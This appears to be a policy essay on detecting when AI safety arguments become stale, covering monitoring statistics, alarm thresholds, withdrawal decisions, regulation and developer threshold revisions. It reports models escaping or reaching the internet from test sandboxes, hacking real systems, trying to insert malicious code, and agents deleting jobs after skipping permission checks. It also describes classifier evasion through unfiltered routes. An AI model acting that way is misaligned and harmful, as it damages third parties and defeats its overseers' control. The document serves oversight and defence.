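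A filter can score perfectly on planted tests and still be easy to beat, because the company wrote the tests to trigger the filter, whereas an attacker words requests to avoid triggering it. The red team's measurements are still needed to show how hard the filter is to beat. Zvi suggests that someone who says they got past Anthropic's classifiers may well have gone around them without needing a jailbreak. The evasion times in the model of Clymer and colleagues would not apply to such a person. In the invented example, if one attempt in ten came through an unfiltered route, the number of extra attacks would rise 2.5 times, even though the filter was as strong as before on every other route.

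### Routes that nobody tests

The company can plant tests only on routes it knows about and considers relevant. In February 2026, Anthropic knew about its human-feedback platforms but did not count them as a source of risk. Planted tests based on that month's report would all have succeeded without covering those platforms.

A developer therefore needs a list of routes that does not depend on anyone's idea of where the risk is. Billing records can reveal missing filter results on customer traffic, but they may not help with contractors, who are not customers. The computers that run the model are a better source, because every answer uses some of their time, whichever route the request took. The developer can compare the number of answers produced with the number of filter results. The human-feedback traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so it should be easy to see in this comparison.

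Developers can also design the system so that a route someone forgot to filter fails visibly. If the servers release an answer only when it comes with a filter result, users on an unfiltered route get no answers and soon complain. Approved exemptions would still need a way around this rule, and the switch that allows them should leave logging on.

### Test environments connected to the internet

When developers measure what a model can do in a cyberattack, they often switch off its other safeguards and rely on an isolated test environment to keep it away from real computers. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. Anthropic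 had relied largely on that configuration as its only layer of defence. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The models had been told that they had no internet access and that their surroundings were simulated. When they saw evidence to the contrary, they may have interpreted it to fit what they had been told. A false assumption about isolation therefore made the models less likely to stop on their own.

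Anthropic found the incidents in July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. In a letter of August 10, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the models had hacked companies "without Anthropic's knowledge". In a follow-up letter, the office asked what period the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Without knowing the period, outsiders could not tell how long the earliest incident had gone unnoticed. (The office treats 141,006 as the number of runs reviewed, so Zvi appears to be mistaken in describing it as the number of times that models had unintended internet access.)

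Testers discovered harmful actions quickly in one case where they knew the models had internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models this access in a test it ran 122 times between July 25 and 28. In ten of those runs, models acted against real targets, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute reported this on August 4, a week after the last run. Knowing about the access gave the testers a reason to check for harm, although it did not prevent it.

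Several other safeguards at Anthropic failed without setting off an alarm.

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Contractors used a stolen key to reach models outside their assigned work, including one without biological filters | A tip from outside, after several weeks |
| AI agents ran on a sensitive computing cluster with permission checks skipped and no monitoring | One of them deleted a large number of jobs |
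| A filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data was misconfigured for several generations of models | Staff were investigating a recent model's behaviour |

This list of disclosed failures may be biased, because a fault that a monitor catches on the first day is less likely to appear in a risk report. Even so, the cases suggest that developers should check directly whether a safeguard is running.

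The planted test for isolation is an attempt to reach an outside address that the company controls. A sealed environment should never let a connection through, so a single success shows that the safeguard has failed, and no statistics are needed. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

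A check before the run cannot catch a connection that opens later. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, so a connection test at the start would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic has therefore added a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during a test. It blocks any flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier could also be off without anyone noticing, so it needs its own planted tests.

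## What should happen once an argument is found to be stale?

Once a company finds that an assumption has failed, it should restrict whatever depended on that assumption, work out who was exposed and since when, and repair the safety argument before lifting the restriction. It should decide how to do most of this before the first alarm, because the people who respond will be under pressure to keep the product running. Current rules specify when developers must update their safety documents, but not how soon they must notice that an update is needed.

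### From the alarm to a new argument

Suppose the biology assistant's company launched a cheap consumer plan on day 5 of the worked example, when the daily count of flagged conversations rose from about ten to 21, then 19 and 17. The CUSUM with a threshold of 5.75 raised its alarm on day 6.

Investigators should first check that the data are sound, because a new classifier version or a duplicated log could double the count even if the users have not changed. To check, investigators can run the previous classifier on the same conversations and look at the count for an unrelated subject, such as laboratory accounting. This check needs its own deadline so that the company can't avoid acting by continuing to doubt its data.

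They then estimate when the change began. This CUSUM puts it at day 5, the day after the sum was last at zero. They can judge how far to trust that estimate by comparing the evidence for other starting days. By the end of day 7, the total is 9.5 nats for a start on day 5 and about 5 nats for a start on day 4 or day 6, so each of those days is about 1% as likely as day 5. If every day was equally likely beforehand, the probability of day 5 is about 98%. Across many such doublings, the estimate would be exactly right about four times in five. It is too early when the sum has already risen above zero by chance before the change, and too late when the first day after the change is quiet by chance.

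Smaller changes are harder to date. If flags had risen from 10 to 13 a day, the plausible starting dates would extend about a week either side of the estimate. If they had drifted upwards by 0.1 a day, the sum would typically leave zero for the last time about a month after the drift began. Investigators should therefore also find the last date with direct evidence that the assumption held, such as a planted test that the filter blocked. When the possible harm is severe, they should review everything since that date. If there is no such date, the assumption may have been false from the start, and the review needs to go back to the release.

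The review has to cover more than the sampled conversations. If the company handles 200,000 conversations a day, the 57 flagged in its three daily samples suggest about 1,140 that would be flagged in the full traffic. Staff can read the 57 first to learn what changed, then run the classifier on every conversation since day 5. Suppose they find most of the extra flags come from the consumer plan, and half of all active accounts now belong to people with no research affiliation.

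The next step is to identify which claims are affected. The assumption that users are mostly researchers has failed. The assumption about attempted misuse is less clear, because the argument allows an average of 15 flags a day. At exactly that rate, chance would produce 57 or more flags in three days about 5% of the time. The alarm shows that the rate has changed from its baseline of ten flags a day, but the status of the 15-a-day limit is still "unknown".

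The main claim can still hold when an assumption fails. In the invented risk model for the assistant's safeguards, a doubling of attempts stays within the board's limit but uses up most of the margin. Attempts could originally have grown 2.8-fold before reaching the limit, but after doubling they can grow by only another 40%.

The company can then choose the narrowest restriction that removes the dependence on the failed assumption.

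| Failed assumption | What else it undermines | Possible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The filter runs on all traffic | The $200,000 cost of beating the filter | Close the unfiltered route |
| Users are mostly researchers | The estimate of how many people attempt misuse | Stop sign-ups to the consumer plan and switch off laboratory help on it |
| Attackers have at most a few people and $50,000 | The claim that attackers cannot afford to beat the filter | Give detailed laboratory help only to verified institutions |
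| The assistant cannot guide an untrained person | Nearly the whole argument | Withdraw the assistant or return to an earlier version without the ability |

The company can impose a temporary restriction before completing the earlier steps. It can close the consumer plan on day 6 and reopen it if the cause turns out to be a duplicated log.

To repair the argument, the board can either end the consumer plan, so that the old assumption holds again, or approve a new argument that covers hobbyists. It should also correct any published conclusion that was wrong, as Anthropic did when it raised its February risk rating after finding the filter gap. The monitoring team then resets the CUSUM to zero and estimates any new baseline only from data collected after the repair.

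Wald's test is well suited to checking whether the repair worked, since the rate should now be either normal or still doubled throughout the test. With a 1% chance of error in each direction, the test would take about two days.

### Two thresholds and alarm fatigue

With two thresholds, the company can investigate early and restrict the system only when the evidence is strong, whereas a single threshold would require the same response to weak and strong evidence. The figures below are for the flagged conversations, assuming one real doubling a year.

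| | Investigate | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM threshold | 1.5 nats | 5.75 nats |
| False alarms | About ten a year | About one every five and a half years |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 9% | About 85% |
| Alarm in the worked example | Day 5 | Day 6 |
| Response | One person reads the flagged conversations that day | The company closes the affected plan until the board meets |

Ten false alarms a year from one monitor are bearable, but twenty such monitors would produce about four a week. Someone who has closed 30 harmless alarms in a row will expect the next to be harmless and check it less carefully. The company can limit this alarm fatigue by using low thresholds only where a check takes minutes, and by recording how long staff spend on each alarm. It can also run drills by secretly adding invented conversations to the stream to see whether anyone responds.

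Google grades its capability thresholds in a similar way. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a September update to the company's safety framework that added "tracked" levels below some of its red lines. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against both a tracked level and a critical one. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first gave only a limited group access to Argon, not the general public.

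A threshold is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what to do when it is crossed. After an alarm, the evidence is usually ambiguous, the loss from a restriction is immediate, and any harm prevented is invisible, so managers can keep asking for one more week of data. The plan should therefore specify the action, the deadline, the person responsible, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Staff may still need to depart from the plan in a situation nobody foresaw. The engineer on call should be free to do more than it requires, but only the release board should be able to approve doing less.

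Anthropic had settled only part of its response when it announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy listed measures to take at that point, including stronger security and comprehensive logs of AI development, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Twenty days later, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy had left such pauses to the company's judgement. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also plans a separate framework on the pace of development, due two months after the threshold announcement.

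### Should withdrawal be the default?

One reason to withdraw a system by default is that the board approved its release on the basis of a safety argument, and once that argument fails, the company is running a system that nobody has shown to be safe. Withdrawal also gives the company a strong reason to investigate quickly, whereas the company benefits from every delay if the system stays available during the investigation.

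But withdrawing a system harms people too. Researchers may be halfway through an experiment that needs the biology assistant, and someone who depends on a companion chatbot may lose it without warning during a crisis. Some users will switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gives a related reason for no longer promising to act alone on risk. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

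Automatic withdrawal also discourages monitoring. If a product team knows that any alarm will take its product offline, it has a reason to ask for high alarm thresholds or no monitor at all.

The share of alarms that are real helps to decide between the two. At the lower threshold, about one alarm in 11 is real, so immediate withdrawal is worthwhile only if a day of undetected change does at least 11 times as much harm as a day without the system. At the higher threshold, it needs to do only 1.2 times as much harm. The stricter condition could easily hold for a biological weapon, at least for the few functions that matter most to an attacker, but it almost certainly would not hold for a rise in rude answers.

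The sensible default depends on whether the harm can be undone. If it can, the company can keep the system available while staff investigate, and set a date when it will restrict access unless the board decides otherwise. If it can't, the company should restrict the affected functions at once and require whoever wants to restore them to justify doing so. It can reduce the disruption to users by keeping their past work accessible and offering an older version, provided that version's safety argument still holds. None of this works for downloaded weights, which the company cannot recall.

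### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires the report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much as Barrett and colleagues recommended for safety cases.

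Measure 1.2 requires developers to assess risk throughout a model's life, with quick tests at trigger points such as a date, an amount of training computation or an expansion of access. Measure 3.5 adds monitoring after release to check whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the report needs an update. Suggested methods include bug bounties, user feedback, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of forums and known malware.

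Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples:

- one of the conditions named in the report has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change materially
- its use, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially
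- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the tests or the risk assessment were materially wrong

These cover changes in the system, changes in the world and assumptions that were false from the start. If the risks are no longer acceptable, or can be expected to become unacceptable soon, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2, 2026, including by ordering recalls.

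Anthropic has revised what prompts an extra analysis between its regular Risk Reports. Under the February version of its policy, it compared a new public model with those in the latest report. It now compares the model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in the documents that accompany releases. Several small improvements can still together prompt an analysis, because Anthropic adds models to the comparison only when it publishes an analysis of them. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards it has described, it generally doesn't report this until the next Risk Report, which may be months away.

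California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of the incidents it defines involve serious harm that has already happened, so a failed assumption does not by itself require a report.

| Rule | Fixed interval | What prompts an earlier update or report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Six months for a developer's most capable models | The grounds in Measure 7.6 | A "reasonable" time after becoming aware, or before releasing a deliberate change |
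| EU safety framework | 12 months | Grounds to think it inadequate or not followed | Update without undue delay after the assessment |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Three to six months | A much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | On release, or 30 days after identifying the internal model |
| California's SB 53 | One year for the framework | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

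The Code's monitoring and update measures, Anthropic's policy and SB 53 set no numerical detection delay or false-alarm rate. Their deadlines for unexpected problems start when the developer discovers the problem. A developer that took eight months to notice a failed assumption and a week to report it could therefore meet the deadline, though a regulator might question whether its monitoring had been adequate. Regulators could require developers to state each monitor's expected detection delay and false-alarm rate, without setting the same figures for every monitor.

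The Code also lets a developer skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. This exempts an unchanged model even if its users or attackers have changed. The grounds in Measure 7.6 still apply to such changes, but only if the developer notices them.

### When the developer moves the threshold

A developer that sets its own thresholds can change them as its models approach them. Anthropic had good reason to expect its models to reach its threshold for automated research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that an earlier version of this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy, and it then changed two of the new thresholds in three further revisions.

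| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | AI must double the pace of progress in capabilities, not just researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| May 26 | For new biological or chemical weapons, a model must replace scarce world-leading experts, not just give expert-backed teams significant help | To match the threat of concern more closely |
| July 8 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |

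The April and July changes each ruled out an easier way to meet the threshold for automated research. Doubling researchers' productivity, for example, would probably come before doubling the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. The May change requires more of the model, but it also counts weapons with consequences comparable to Covid-19, whereas Anthropic had originally counted only those far worse.

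The reasons are plausible, and Anthropic published each revision with a list of changes. It later announced that it had met the revised threshold, at a time when, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that its July models had not met it. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid ever meeting it. As of December 2, Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still listed the July version as current, so the company had not changed the wording again after the announcement.

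The February rewrite probably mattered more, because it changed what happens when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company has less reason to move a threshold when crossing it has few consequences, so a stable threshold does not by itself show that a policy is strict.

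When developers revise a threshold, they could apply both the old and new versions for a while and publish both results. If a model crosses only the old threshold, readers can see what the revision changed and decide whether the reason for it is good enough.

### Outside review and expiry dates

An outside reviewer can check whether a new threshold is reasonable and whether a rebuilt argument supports its conclusion. These reviews can be critical, as METR's review of Anthropic's February report was, but a reviewer depends on the developer for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that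 Anthropic had redacted evidence, but not the evidence itself.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The November announcement relied on expectations about future models, and Zinner notes that the company did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. So it is unclear whether the rule applies to any current model. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, can request a review at any time, although Zvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

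The EU Code gives outsiders firmer rights in some respects. Developers must generally offer enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Outside review is too slow to be the first response to an alarm. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days, and the biology assistant's company should restrict the consumer plan well before then. Review is more useful before the board lifts a restriction or renews an approval.

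An expiry date deals with assumptions that fail without setting off an alarm. The intervals in the EU Code and Anthropic's policy are weaker than expiry dates, because approval does not automatically lapse if a report is late. With a true expiry date, access to the biology assistant would shrink to a few verified laboratories on a set day unless the board had approved a renewed argument. Delay would then be against the company's interest, and nobody would have to prove that an assumption had failed.

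The right length for an approval and the age limit on monitoring data both depend on how long assumptions last. If failures are equally likely on any day, a six-month approval keeps the chance of an unnoticed failure below 5% only if the assumption lasts about ten years or more on average. For shorter-lived assumptions, the company has to renew the approval more often, accept more risk or narrow the deployment.

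Frequent renewals can also make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The concern about rushing is reasonable, but the case also shows how easily a missed deadline can lead to a longer interval. A board can grant a short extension and restrict access in the meantime, so that testers get the time they need while fewer people are exposed to a system whose safety argument has not been renewed.
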